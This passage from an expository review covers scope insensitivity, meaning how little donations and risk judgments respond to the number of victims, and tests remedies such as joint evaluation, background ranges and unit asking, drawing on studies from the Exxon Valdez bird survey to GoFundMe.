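# Restoring sensitivity to scale in risk judgments and risk communication

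## What insensitivity to scale is and how a remedy can be tested

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency of a valuation, feeling or judgment to change little when the size of the problem changes greatly. Economists encountered it in the 1980s, in surveys that put a money value on lakes and wildlife. Psychologists have since studied it mainly in charitable giving and in decisions about saving lives. It matters to governments that weigh risks against one another and to anyone who must explain a very large risk to the public. Researchers have tried various remedies, and whether a remedy works depends on what they measure.

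### The bird study

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to base their damage claims on contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market. The company hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported the team's findings in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*.

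Shoppers in two malls filled in a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. They read that a federal rule could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and that consumers would bear the cost through higher prices. They wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. Each shopper randomly received one of three versions, in which the nets would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups, each of 281 to 288 people.

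The economist Richard Carson (1997) objects in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that people filled in the study's forms by themselves in a shopping mall, that many of them were young, and that a few very large answers distort the means. The wording may also have made the difference in deaths less noticeable. Each version gave the deaths both as a count and as a share of the 8.5 million birds on the flyway, and the shares were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A shopper who noticed only the share would have seen a small quantity in any version. Carson still concedes that the study probably counts as evidence for insensitivity.

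### Related terms

Researchers use further terms when the victims are people. Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows, so ten deaths may distress a reader more than one, but much less than ten times as much. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that sympathy or help falls as the number rises. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, describe an experiment in which compassion for children in need dropped as soon as more than one child was in danger. Usage varies, though, and *Scope Insensitivity* uses "psychophysical numbing" for a response that flattens and "psychic numbing" only for one that shrinks.

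The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a specific, described victim more than unnamed or statistical ones. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, give the example of "Baby Jessica", a girl who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and for whom strangers donated more than $700,000. The singularity effect is the tendency to help one identified victim more than a group of identified victims, so it persists even when everyone in the group has a name and a face. Both effects are less certain than their fame suggests, because several of the studies behind the identifiable victim effect have failed to replicate, as Schubert and Caviola warn.

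### Scale elasticity, level and slope

"Changes little" is too vague to test a remedy with. Scale elasticity makes it exact: it is the percentage change in response for a one per cent change in the number affected. If people give a response R1 to a problem affecting N1 and a response R2 to one affecting N2, then

elasticity = ln(R2/R1) / ln(N2/N1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A value of 0 means that the number has no effect, and a value of 1 means that the response grows in full proportion. For the birds, from the smallest number to the largest, the sum is ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000), which is 0.095 divided by 4.605, or about 0.02.

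The formula follows from a model that Dickert and colleagues use, R = X × N^b, in which X is the response to a single victim. Dividing the equation for the second problem by the equation for the first cancels X and leaves R2/R1 = (N2/N1)^b, and taking logarithms gives b, the elasticity. If R stands for feeling, the model also describes psychic numbing, in which feeling per victim weakens as N grows (b below 1), and compassion fade, in which total feeling falls (b below 0).

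Economists reached the same idea separately. In *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) divide the percentage change in willingness to pay by the percentage change in scope, each taken around the midpoint of its range. For the birds, that gives about 0.05. The two formulas agree closely over small ranges but differ over a hundredfold range, where the logarithmic version is safer because it returns b exactly.

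Elasticity also puts results that are otherwise hard to compare on one scale. In a 1999 analysis of what dollar answers to questions about public issues mean, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade present several experiments as examples of the same failure. The table lists three of them alongside the bird study and a later run of the bird questionnaire, in which Schkade and Payne had 87 people think aloud as they answered. Carson gives the figures for that later run.

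| What varied | Increase in number or risk | Change in stated payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved, mall survey (means) | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds saved, thinking aloud (medians) | 100 times | $25 to $50 | 0.15 |
| Wilderness areas protected, western US | 57 times | up 28% | 0.06 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented, UK | 3 times | up 29% | 0.23 |
| Risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 times | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 |

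People were about equally sensitive to scale for drinking water and road injuries, although the fourfold rise for drinking water looks far more impressive than the 29 per cent rise for road injuries. The bird study, the usual textbook case, is extreme, but all five values are still far below 1.

The model separates two things a remedy might change. The level (X) is how large the response is overall, and the slope (b) is how much it changes with the number affected. Suppose a charity adds a photograph to the bird appeal and every answer doubles, to $160 for 2,000 birds and $176 for 200,000. The charity raises twice as much money, but the elasticity is still 0.02. Now suppose a different change halves the original answer for 2,000 birds to $40 and leaves the answer for 200,000 at $88. The elasticity rises to 0.17, although people give less in total and no more to the larger problem. Fundraisers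 mostly want to raise the level, but someone who wants large risks to get more attention than small ones needs to raise the slope, which an experiment with only one number of victims cannot measure.

Whether a response to number is statistically significant is a separate question from how large it is. Answers in the bird study varied widely, with standard deviations of $132 to $187, which imply that the data fit any elasticity up to about 0.1. The study therefore easily excludes a proportional effect of number, but not a small one. With the top and bottom answers trimmed, Carson finds a statistically significant rise in payments with the share of birds saved (p = 0.001), but the fitted line only goes from about $48 to somewhat under $70, an elasticity of roughly 0.07.

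### How researchers design the tests

The bird study is a between-subject test because each person saw one number and the researchers compared groups. In a within-subject test, the same person answers for two or more numbers. People judge one option alone in separate evaluation, and two or more side by side in joint evaluation. Joint evaluation is always within-subject, but people in a within-subject test may also see the cases one at a time. Most real appeals for help arrive alone, as Schubert and Caviola point out, and the reader has little idea what a usual appeal would look like.

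A within-subject test encourages people to give consistent answers. Someone who has offered $80 for 2,000 birds and is then asked about 20,000 can see that only the number has changed, and will guess that it matters. They can also compare their second answer with their first. Offering $80 again would value the additional 18,000 birds at nothing, and few people want to seem that careless, even to themselves. Kahneman and colleagues describe both the shift of attention to the number and the use of the first answer as a standard of comparison. Dickert and colleagues add that people like their valuations to agree with one another. Unit asking relies on this tendency by asking what a person would give to one beneficiary before asking about the whole group. Valuations that rise steeply with the number in a within-subject test therefore show that people can use the number once something has prompted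 them, but are weaker evidence about how people respond to a single appeal.

The prompt also doesn't make people respond in proportion to scale. Kahneman and Ritov showed respondents messages about population declines of various sizes in animals ranging from popular to obscure. A steeper decline raised contributions by about the same amount for every animal. Someone responding in proportion would multiply each animal's value by the number lost, so a steeper decline would add much more for a popular animal than for an obscure one.

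Carson thinks critics have dismissed within-subject tests too quickly. One practical point in his favor is that comparing groups takes much larger samples for the same precision, because people differ so much in what they will pay for the same thing. The think-aloud study had fewer than 31 people per version, and its means ($84, $62 and $122) rise in order only if one drops the two largest answers.

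Willingness to donate is the amount a person says they would give, and it is usually hypothetical. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues, the economist Kevin Boyle recalls early comparisons of stated and cash payments. For deer-hunting permits, stated values were too high by 25 and 33 per cent in two experiments and about right in a third. For strawberries, there was no significant gap. Those are errors in the level of stated values, for goods that people know how to buy. If everyone overstates by a third regardless of the number of victims, elasticity is unaffected. Researchers have to test whether the overstatement stays the same as the number of victims grows. They also have to test remedies with real donations, because a remedy that raises stated gifts may not raise real ones.

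The think-aloud data also show why preregistration matters. Schkade and Payne tested whether payments differed across the three versions and got p-values of 0.42 using dollar amounts and 0.18 using logarithms. Carson reanalyzed the same answers with a test that accounted for the numerical order of the versions and got a p-value below 0.05. All three analyses are defensible, so a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the data can reach either conclusion. Preregistration removes most of that freedom by requiring researchers to file the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. Replication repeats the study with new people to show whether the result was a fluke of the first sample.

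### Is full proportionality the right standard?

There is a simple argument that elasticity should be 1 for lives. If every life counts the same, a hundred deaths are a hundred times as bad as one. People tend to accept this when researchers put it to them directly. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people at the University of Vienna how a charity should share out money in a village short of food. The participants rated a strictly proportional rule highest, and nobody chose a rule under which aid shrank as the number of hungry people rose. Proportionality may even be too weak when deaths threaten the survival of a whole group. Dickert and colleagues argue that each further death can then matter more than the last, with human extinction as the limiting case.

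The amount a person should *pay* need not be proportional to scale. A household that offers $80 a year for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to stay proportional, which most households can't afford. Dugstad and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary, well-behaved preferences can produce any elasticity between 0 and 1, however close to 0. They see no basis for requiring a fixed minimum elasticity, and quote the panel of economists that the US government convened after the Exxon Valdez spill. The panel asked only that answers not be "implausibly unresponsive" and called this a judgment call. Dugstad and colleagues' own elasticity estimates, from Norwegians' preferences about renewable energy, range from 0.13 to 0.58.

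Doubt about one's own effect is another legitimate reason for a flat response. A donor may believe that $80 rescues the same few birds whether 2,000 or 200,000 are dying, or that the larger scheme will never happen. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation*, found that sensitivity improved once they accounted for how likely respondents thought the promised good was to be delivered.

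These defences explain why nobody should expect a figure of $8,000, but they do less to explain one as low as $88. Kahneman and colleagues reasonably reject the appeal to limited budgets because the sums are so small. A household that can afford $80 for birds can generally afford $120. The shoppers were also valuing a rule that would cover the ponds and save the stated number of birds, so they had less reason than charity donors to think their own contribution would make little difference.

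These excuses don't apply to estimates of fact, because a person's budget doesn't limit what they may believe about how many people a flood has killed, or how many more lives one programme saves than another. Schubert and Caviola report surveys in which lay people and experts compared the most effective charities for the global poor with the average one. Lay people typically answered that the best are 1.5 to 2 times as effective, while the experts' average answer was 100 times. Expert estimates can be wrong, but a gap that wide must come from somebody's error, not from differences in taste or income. Kahneman and colleagues find the same neglect in other factual judgments, for instance when people draw conclusions from a sample with little regard for its size. An elasticity well below 1 is therefore a fault to correct in judgments about how large a risk is, while for donations it may or may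 not be.

### Five explanations

Researchers disagree about why the number drops out, and each explanation points to a different remedy.

One explanation for insensitivity to scale is that people lack a comparison. It is hard to say whether a programme that saves 80 lives is a good one without knowing what other programmes achieve, whereas saving 80 per cent of those at risk is plainly good. Psychologists call the ease of judging a quantity on its own its evaluability. On this view, people already care about numbers and need only something to compare them with.

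A closely related explanation is that people do not understand the numbers themselves, so twenty thousand and two hundred thousand both seem like "a lot". The remedy is then to translate the numbers into something familiar, or simply to inform people. Information helps somewhat. When Schubert, Caviola and their co-workers told people about the hundredfold gap between charities, the share who gave a whole $100 to the better one rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The other 44 per cent knew of the gap and still split the money.

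Perhaps they understood the number but it did not affect how they felt. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people who are asked the bird question picture an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and decide how much to pay based on how that image affects them. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If this is right, explaining the number better will achieve little unless the explanation also changes what people picture, for example by presenting scattered victims as a single group.

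Others think insensitivity to scale comes from a sense of futility. Donors like to feel that they have made a difference, and thinking about the people they cannot help makes giving less satisfying, an effect called pseudoinefficacy. If this explanation is right, showing donors something specific that their money will do should help, while stressing the full size of a disaster could reduce donations.

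The last explanation is that people answer by quick intuition and would respect the number if they stopped to reason. The Vienna participants fit this account. After endorsing proportional aid, most of them preferred a project that would feed 102 of 115 people at risk to one that would feed 105 of 247. However, a difference of only three lives makes this a weak test.

More than one of the explanations can be true, and a single finding often fits several of them. In an experiment that Dickert and colleagues describe, people judged it more beneficial to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. They may have found 41 per cent easier to judge than 4,500, or felt that rescuing 2 per cent of a camp was futile. The success of a remedy can be ambiguous in the same way. Showing a small case next to a large one gives people a comparison, but it may also make them stop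 and think, so its success alone would not show whether they had lacked a comparison or had not thought enough.

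## Showing small and large cases side by side

If people ignore scale because they have nothing to compare a number with, showing them a second case next to the first should be enough to restore their sensitivity to scale. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which one comparison, or one sentence of background, made people use a number they had otherwise ignored.

### Why a number seen alone has little effect

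Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were studying music and had $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one, while those who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

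Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know how many entries a music dictionary usually has. Students who see one book alone cannot tell whether 10,000 entries is good or poor, so the number hardly affects their price. They can easily tell that a torn cover is bad, so they base their price mainly on the cover. When they see both books together, they notice that one has twice as many entries. The comparison does little to help them judge the cover, which now matters less than the entries. According to this evaluability hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge in isolation have more influence when people compare options.

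In the dictionary experiment, students who saw both books clearly preferred the fuller one (p < 0.001), but the preference for the intact book among students who saw only one could have been due to chance (p = 0.1). The experiment is therefore better evidence that people use a number when they can compare options than that they favor the smaller option when they can't.

Hsee also measured how easy each attribute was to judge. Students set a salary for one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students also rated how clearly they understood each figure on a four-point scale, and the ratings were 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the program count. As the hypothesis predicts, the program count mattered more when students saw both programmers. Hsee,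 Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report salaries of $32,700 for the better student and $26,800 for the more experienced programmer when students saw only one candidate, and $31,200 and $33,200 when they saw both.

Telling people the usual range of a number can also help them judge it, even without a second option to compare. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the clearer one or $256 for the one that held more discs. Other students also saw only one player, but Hsee told them that distortion on most players ranges from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. They offered $222 for the clearer one and $177 for the one that held more discs, much as if they had compared the two.

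Hsee and colleagues then varied this background knowledge. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score and one kind of background information.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
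| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without background information, people's ratings barely change with the score. When told the average, people rate scores above it as good and scores below it as bad, but they respond to every difference only when they know the full range. The type of background information should matter for death tolls too. A reader who learns that a typical flood kills 50 people would recognise both 2,000 and 200,000 deaths as terrible, but might still judge them about equally bad. A range can also be too wide. Hsee and colleagues expect a gap of 20 points to look smaller on a scale from 400 to 800 than on one from 550 to 650. By the same logic, someone who compares every disaster with the death of all humanity might see little difference between 2,000 deaths and 200,000.

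Hsee and colleagues use the hypothesis to explain the bird study. The shoppers didn't know how many birds usually die in oil ponds, so 2,000 and 200,000 left the same impression, just as 1,100 and 1,400 did for students who knew nothing about the exam. The hypothesis predicts a steeper response when people see the numbers together, and an experiment with polar bears supports this. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports that Hsee and other co-workers found people offered no more to save 200 bears than 100 when they saw one number, but almost twice as much when they saw both. Elasticity rose from about 0 to nearly 1. No other remedy could do much better, although some of the gain may come from the pressure to be consistent in any within-subject test.

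### One sick child or seven

Unlike the polar bear and dictionary studies, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) tested side-by-side comparison with real money. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem had just earned 20 shekels in an unrelated experiment. They then read about children with a fatal illness, saw their names, ages and photographs, and could put a donation in a sealed envelope. The money went to an Israeli charity for children with cancer.

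In the first experiment, each student read one appeal. Those who read about a single child gave 10.71 shekels on average, and those who read about eight children gave 5.03, although saving the one child or all eight required the same total of 1.5 million shekels. This gap appeared only when the children had names and faces. A preregistered replication of a related experiment later tested 2,003 Americans and found no extra help for a single identified victim.

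The second experiment, with 185 students, added a side-by-side comparison. Some students saw an appeal for either one child or a group of seven. Others saw both appeals on one page and could give to either or both, and another group saw both but could give to only one.

| How students saw the appeals | Mean gift to one child (shekels) | Mean gift to seven children (shekels) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
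| One appeal each | 9.50 | 5.60 | −0.27 |
| Both, free to give to either or both | 2.45 | 3.04 | 0.11 |
| Both, allowed to give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 | 0.43 |

Seeing the two appeals together removed the single child's advantage, but it did not make students give according to the number of lives. When they could divide their money, donations to the child and to the group of seven did not differ significantly (p = 0.46), and 20 of the 37 students who gave anything gave the same amount to both. This looks more like an attempt to be fair to two appeals than a judgment about how many lives were at stake. Students clearly favored the group only when they had to choose between the two.

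### Lives saved or low overheads

Charities usually differ in more than how many people they help. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) studied how people weigh lives saved against overheads, the share of donations that a charity spends on administration, in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*. They expected overheads to work like the torn cover, because spending 60 per cent on administration sounds bad even without a comparison, whereas few people know whether saving five lives per $1,000 is good.

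In one study, 94 Americans said how much of a hypothetical $500 they would give to charity. One charity spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other had lower overheads but saved fewer than half as many lives. Among people who saw only one charity, those shown the more effective one offered $156, and those shown the one with lower overheads offered $254. People who saw both gave $310 to the more effective charity and $102 to the other.

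The second study contains a purer test of scale, because two of its charities both spent 5 per cent on administration and differed only in whether they saved five lives or two. People who saw one of them offered $284 for five lives or $316 for two, a difference well within chance. People who saw both gave $358 to the charity saving five lives and $60 to the one saving two. The elasticity of those two gifts is about 1.9, compared with 1 for full proportionality. But proportionality is the wrong standard for dividing money between charities that differ only in effectiveness, because every dollar given to the weaker one would save more lives at the other. The best gift to the weaker charity is nothing, so even people who saw the numbers side by side gave up part of the benefit.

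Overheads still affected donations too. As the effective charity's administration costs rose from 5 to 30 to 90 per cent, donations to it in the comparison fell from $358 to $294 to $241, although it still saved five lives per $1,000. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people also value low overheads for their own sake. But some participants may have doubted that a charity could save that many lives with a tenth of its income.

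Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, ran a preregistered replication of the first study with 250 people in Britain. When human lives were at stake, people who saw only one charity offered £79 to the one with low overheads or £65 to the more effective one. Those who saw both offered £65 to the effective charity and £35 to the other. The evidence for the difference in separate evaluation is weak, since it is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045). The evidence for the preference in joint evaluation is much stronger (p = 0.002). For animal charities, both differences were in the same direction but not significant.

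### Numbers that people notice and set aside

If people neglect scale only because they have nothing to compare a case with, they should usually favor the larger of two cases shown side by side. Erlandsson tested this in ten studies with 9,187 participants, who read about hypothetical medical projects. Some rated one project, some rated two side by side and divided money between them, and some had to choose one of two.

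In one study, seeing two projects side by side weakened people's preference for the one that treated a higher percentage of patients, but did not remove it. For the same money, one project could treat four patients out of four and the other six out of a hundred. People who saw only one project rated the smaller at 73 out of 100 and the larger at 44. People who saw both still preferred the smaller, by 80 to 63, and divided the money almost evenly. When a separate group had to choose, 46 per cent picked the smaller project, even though it saved fewer lives. In a second version, where the smaller project could treat four patients out of five, 38 per cent picked it.

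Family ties had a stronger effect. Participants rated a project for three strangers above one for a single relative when they saw both, but 70 per cent of those who had to choose saved the relative. Having to choose reduced the influence of the number of people helped, although it had increased that influence in Jerusalem. People also preferred saving fewer patients now to saving more a year later, but they did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones.

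Erlandsson explains the pattern with a second property of an attribute, its justifiability, or how much people think it should influence the decision. Most people can't defend valuing a child more because they have seen a photograph, so the photograph loses its influence once they notice that they are weighing it against the number of lives. They can defend helping a relative, or someone who is ill today, so they keep those preferences when they compare the options. Not understanding what a number means is therefore only part of the problem. A comparison will do little for future victims if people think it reasonable to put present victims first.

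The number of patients had a weak and inconsistent effect on participants who saw only one project. They set aside more of a budget to treat six patients out of six (51 per cent) than four out of four (44 per cent), but less to treat six Americans (38 per cent) than four (42 per cent). This fits the evaluability hypothesis, although a difference of two patients is unlikely to produce a large effect anyway.

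### More for the many or less for the one

Showing two cases together can make people more sensitive to scale by raising help for the larger case or lowering help for the smaller one. In the Jerusalem experiment, the effect came entirely from lower giving to the smaller case. The seven children received 5.60 shekels when students saw them alone and 5.29 when students had to choose, while the single child's gift fell from 9.50 to 2.29. Students who saw only the single child also gave significantly more than students who saw both appeals gave in total. Kogut and Ritov warn that comparing these amounts is awkward because the two appeals were competing for the same 20 shekels. But real donors also have limited money, and a charity that replaced its single-child appeal with a comparison would have lost income.

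In Spiteri's replication, the effective charity received about £65 whether people saw it alone or next to the other, while the charity with low overheads received less when the two were shown together. Participants who saw both charities gave away the full £100, so a gain for one had to come from the other. Caviola and colleagues did find that donations to the effective charity rose, from $156 to $310, but their participants had $500 of hypothetical money and had not been close to spending it all.

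The clearest increase comes from two experiments on hypothetical donations, in which Americans could support both cancer research and an amateur baseball league. In the first, 44 per cent of those who saw only the cancer research appeal said they would give the $75 requested, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw it beside the baseball appeal. Support for baseball barely changed. In the second, with 686 people and a $50 request for cancer research, support for cancer research rose from 50 to 83 per cent when the appeals appeared together, whether the baseball request was for $20, $50 or $80.

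The participants also rated the benefit to recipients and the cost to themselves. In the first experiment, people who saw only one cause rated cancer research about as beneficial as amateur baseball, while people who saw both rated cancer research as far more beneficial. In the second experiment, seeing both also made giving to cancer research feel less costly, and people reported warmer feelings about it. Comparison may change how people feel about a cause as well as how they reason about it, which makes it harder to distinguish the view that people lack a comparison from the view that they lack feeling. The ratings came after the decision to give, though, so some people may have adjusted them to match it. The experiments also varied the importance of the cause, not the number of people it would help.

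Comparison can help a government divide a fixed budget between risks, even though it fails to raise the total, if it moves money from a small risk to a large one. A campaign seeking new money has less reason for confidence, because the total fell in the only one of these experiments in which people gave their own money.

### Photographs on GoFundMe

A donor who browses a crowdfunding site sees many appeals at once, so the laboratory results suggest that larger groups should do at least as well as single victims. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, tested this on GoFundMe. Meier expected larger groups to do better, partly because of experiments by Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, in which people who saw several appeals, either together or one after another, gave more to the larger groups of victims. Earlier research on joint evaluation had been less consistent, and Meier notes that one study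 found less help for larger groups even when people compared them.

Meier collected 64,024 projects from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and used image-recognition software to count the people in each project's main photograph. The average project showed 2.6 people and raised $4,390. A project for a sick child differs from one for a football team in more than the number of people shown, so Meier compared projects in the same category with similar written descriptions. Projects with more people in the photograph raised either more money or about the same amount, depending on the analysis.

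The GoFundMe evidence is valuable because the donors were real and did not know that anyone was studying them. If a larger group strongly discouraged donors in ordinary use, the effect should have appeared in a sample this large. But the data can't establish that comparison caused the result, because GoFundMe has no matching group of donors who saw each project alone. If people respond only weakly to a single identified victim in the first place, the site would produce the same result without comparison.

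The people who post group photographs may also differ from those who post portraits. A family of five probably has more friends and colleagues to ask than someone who lives alone, and the project descriptions may not reveal this. Many donors arrive through a link from a friend and never see another project. Meier therefore adjusted for how often people had shared each project on social media. But donating can also lead people to share a project, and adjusting for a result of donating can create a false association, so Meier repeated the analysis without this adjustment and found a stronger effect.

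The photograph also doesn't show how many people will benefit. A picture of one child can accompany an appeal for a whole region, and a family portrait can accompany an appeal for one sick parent. The study concerns the number of people a donor sees, usually no more than twelve, and gives little guidance about disasters that affect thousands.

### Is the side-by-side answer better?

When people judge an option differently after seeing it alone than after comparing it with another, somebody has to decide which judgment to trust. In some cases the judgment made without a comparison is plainly a mistake. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above one that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw just one of the sets. Paying less for the larger set can't be justified, since the buyer could throw the broken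 pieces away.

Comparison can mislead too. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper choosing between two loudspeakers, one ugly but with slightly clearer sound. In the shop the shopper can hear the difference and buys the ugly one. At home the shopper has no other speaker to compare it with, and notices the ugliness but not the better sound. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) includes another example, collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a criminal conviction, while a rival would create 1,000 jobs and has no conviction. Voters tend to favor the first candidate when they compare the two and the second when they judge each alone. A voter who thinks honesty matters more than any job forecast could reasonably say that the comparison drew attention to the wrong thing.

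The loudspeaker argument is weak when applied to saving lives. It applies only when the buyer's own experience is the whole purpose of the purchase, and the 200th polar bear is alive whether or not the donor notices. Hsee and colleagues accept that comparison is probably better when the goal is to find the most valuable option. The argument about the candidates is harder to dismiss, because people may have good reasons to give weight to something other than the number.

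Bazerman and co-workers proposed a rival explanation for why answers change, in which people judging one option follow what they want, while a comparison makes them attend to what they think they should want. Hsee and colleagues reply that this can't explain why a sentence about distortion reversed the prices of CD players, and that it is often unclear which attribute is the "should". Both replies are convincing for CD players but weaker for lives. Almost everyone knows that they should save more people, so joint evaluation may partly measure a wish to appear consistent and decent.

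That wish doesn't explain everything, though, because people don't always follow the number when they see it. Kogut and Ritov reduced the pressure by removing the single child from the group photograph, so that preferring that child no longer implied that the others in the group had no value. The single child still lost its advantage. Erlandsson's participants were willing to choose one relative over three strangers. People seem to use a comparison to work out which considerations they are prepared to defend, and the number of lives is usually among them. That is a good reason to trust the joint answer over the separate one, but not to assume that people held that preference all along.

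### When the next case arrives alone

Because people usually see an appeal on its own, a lasting benefit would require them to think of a comparison themselves. Hsee and colleagues doubt that they will, since people who see a single option do not automatically think of alternatives. They note, however, that someone who judges several cases in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare. This could explain why Garinther and co-workers found more help for larger groups even when the appeals came one after another. Still, the first case in any series gets no benefit, and the benefit to later ones depends on memory. Kogut and Ritov, Caviola and colleagues, and Erlandsson all measured responses in a single sitting, so we can't tell from their results whether someone who compares two famines today will judge a third more accurately next month.

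Background knowledge is more likely to have a lasting effect. The students who learned the range of exam scores could judge a single applicant, as an admissions officer who has read thousands of applications does every day. Similarly, readers who knew roughly how many people different kinds of disaster kill could use that knowledge to judge any new figure. Human extinction has no past cases to learn from, and the closest comparison is an imagined catastrophe that leaves some people alive. A charity with one appeal and one group of victims can also build a comparison into the request, as unit asking does.

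## Asking about one person before the group

In unit asking, a fundraiser first asks how much someone would give to help one person, then how much they will give to help the whole group. In most experiments on donations, people give more to the group after answering the first question. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people also become more sensitive to the group's size.

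### The kindergarten appeal

Baron and Greene's *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (1996) included an early version of the procedure, in which people said what they would pay for one unit of a good before they priced ten. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues named the method in *Unit Asking* (2013) and applied it to charity. They asked 180 people to imagine that a kindergarten principal wanted donations to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Some people said only how much they would give for the 20 children. Others first said how much they would give for one child, then how much for all 20. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, the first group offered about $18 on average and the second about $49.

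Hsee, Zhang and colleagues explain the increase by proposing that donors start out insensitive to number and then try to be consistent. Another group in the experiment, who heard only about one child, offered about $15, so the elasticity of donations between one child and 20 was only 0.06. Someone who answers the unit question therefore tends to name roughly what they would otherwise have offered for everyone. Repeating that amount for all 20 would be inconsistent, so they raise it.

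Under this explanation, the boost depends on the original insensitivity. A donor who would give $1 for one child and $20 for 20 is already consistent and has no reason to change either figure. The explanation also doesn't require a proportional response. At $15 per child, a proportional donation for 20 children would be $300, but people offered $49. Consistency only requires valuing many children more than one. A donor can satisfy it by going from $15 for one child to $30 for a kindergarten, whether it has 20 pupils or 200, so larger groups might still receive no more than smaller ones even if the explanation is right.

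Hsee, Zhang and colleagues also tried the method in two real fund-raisers. In one, 320 employees of a Chinese company could donate to 40 students in rural Sichuan. In the other, 101 wealthy business students could support the research of 70 doctoral students. The question about one person was hypothetical, and only the amount given for the whole group counted. The Association for Psychological Science says the method increased donations by about 90 per cent among the employees and more than 500 per cent among the business students, but the ratios in a later replication work out to increases of 65 and 344 per cent. The researchers suspect that the business students responded more strongly because they had more money to spare, but 101 people is a small sample for something as variable as donations.

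### Replications

In *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, Simmons (2013) repeated the hypothetical kindergarten experiment twice. The first replication used new materials without a photograph of a child and had about 100 people per group. The second used the original materials and had about 150 per group. Simmons measured the effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.24 in the first replication (p = 0.089) and 0.48 in the second (p < 0.001). In the original experiment, which had about 45 people per group, it was 0.88. The effect is probably real but smaller than it first appeared.

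Simmons also found that people told only about one child offered less than people told only about 20. This gap was larger in the first replication, where unit asking had the smaller effect. The two-step explanation predicts this pattern, since people who are already sensitive to number will name a lower first amount. But the two replications also differed in their materials, so this is only weak evidence for the explanation.

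A preregistered experiment with 1,039 Americans in February 2020 extended unit asking from children to 20 koalas rescued from a forest fire and to forest fires in 20 places. Across all three causes, unit asking raised the typical gift from about $9 to about $13, based on averages on a logarithmic scale. The effect did not differ significantly between children, koalas and forests (p = 0.11). Many people still offered the same amount for all 20 as they had for one.

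The largest set of replications comes from Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. They ran five studies with 7,996 participants in total, and in four of the studies they compared hypothetical donations with and without unit asking. The table shows their results alongside those of the original experiment. In Study 5, half of the participants in the unit-asking groups first named an amount for five children instead of one.

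| Appeal | Mean gift, group question only | Mean gift, unit question first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 20 kindergarten children | $18 | $49 | 2.7 |
| Study 1, 20 kindergarten children | $47 | $90 | 1.9 |
| Study 2, 20 kindergarten children | $55 | $106 | 1.9 |
| Study 4, 20 children with cancer | $42 | $79 | 1.9 |
| Study 5, 20 kindergarten children | $39 | $63 | 1.6 |
| Study 5, 200 kindergarten children | $75 | $204 | 2.7 |

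Unit asking repeatedly doubled the average gift, roughly. But donations varied so much between people that the effects in Studies 1, 2 and 4 correspond to a d of only about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.36, in line with Simmons's results. Unit asking increased gifts to the group, whereas deliberation, in one earlier experiment, lowered gifts to a single victim without raising gifts to many.

### Why the first answer changes the second

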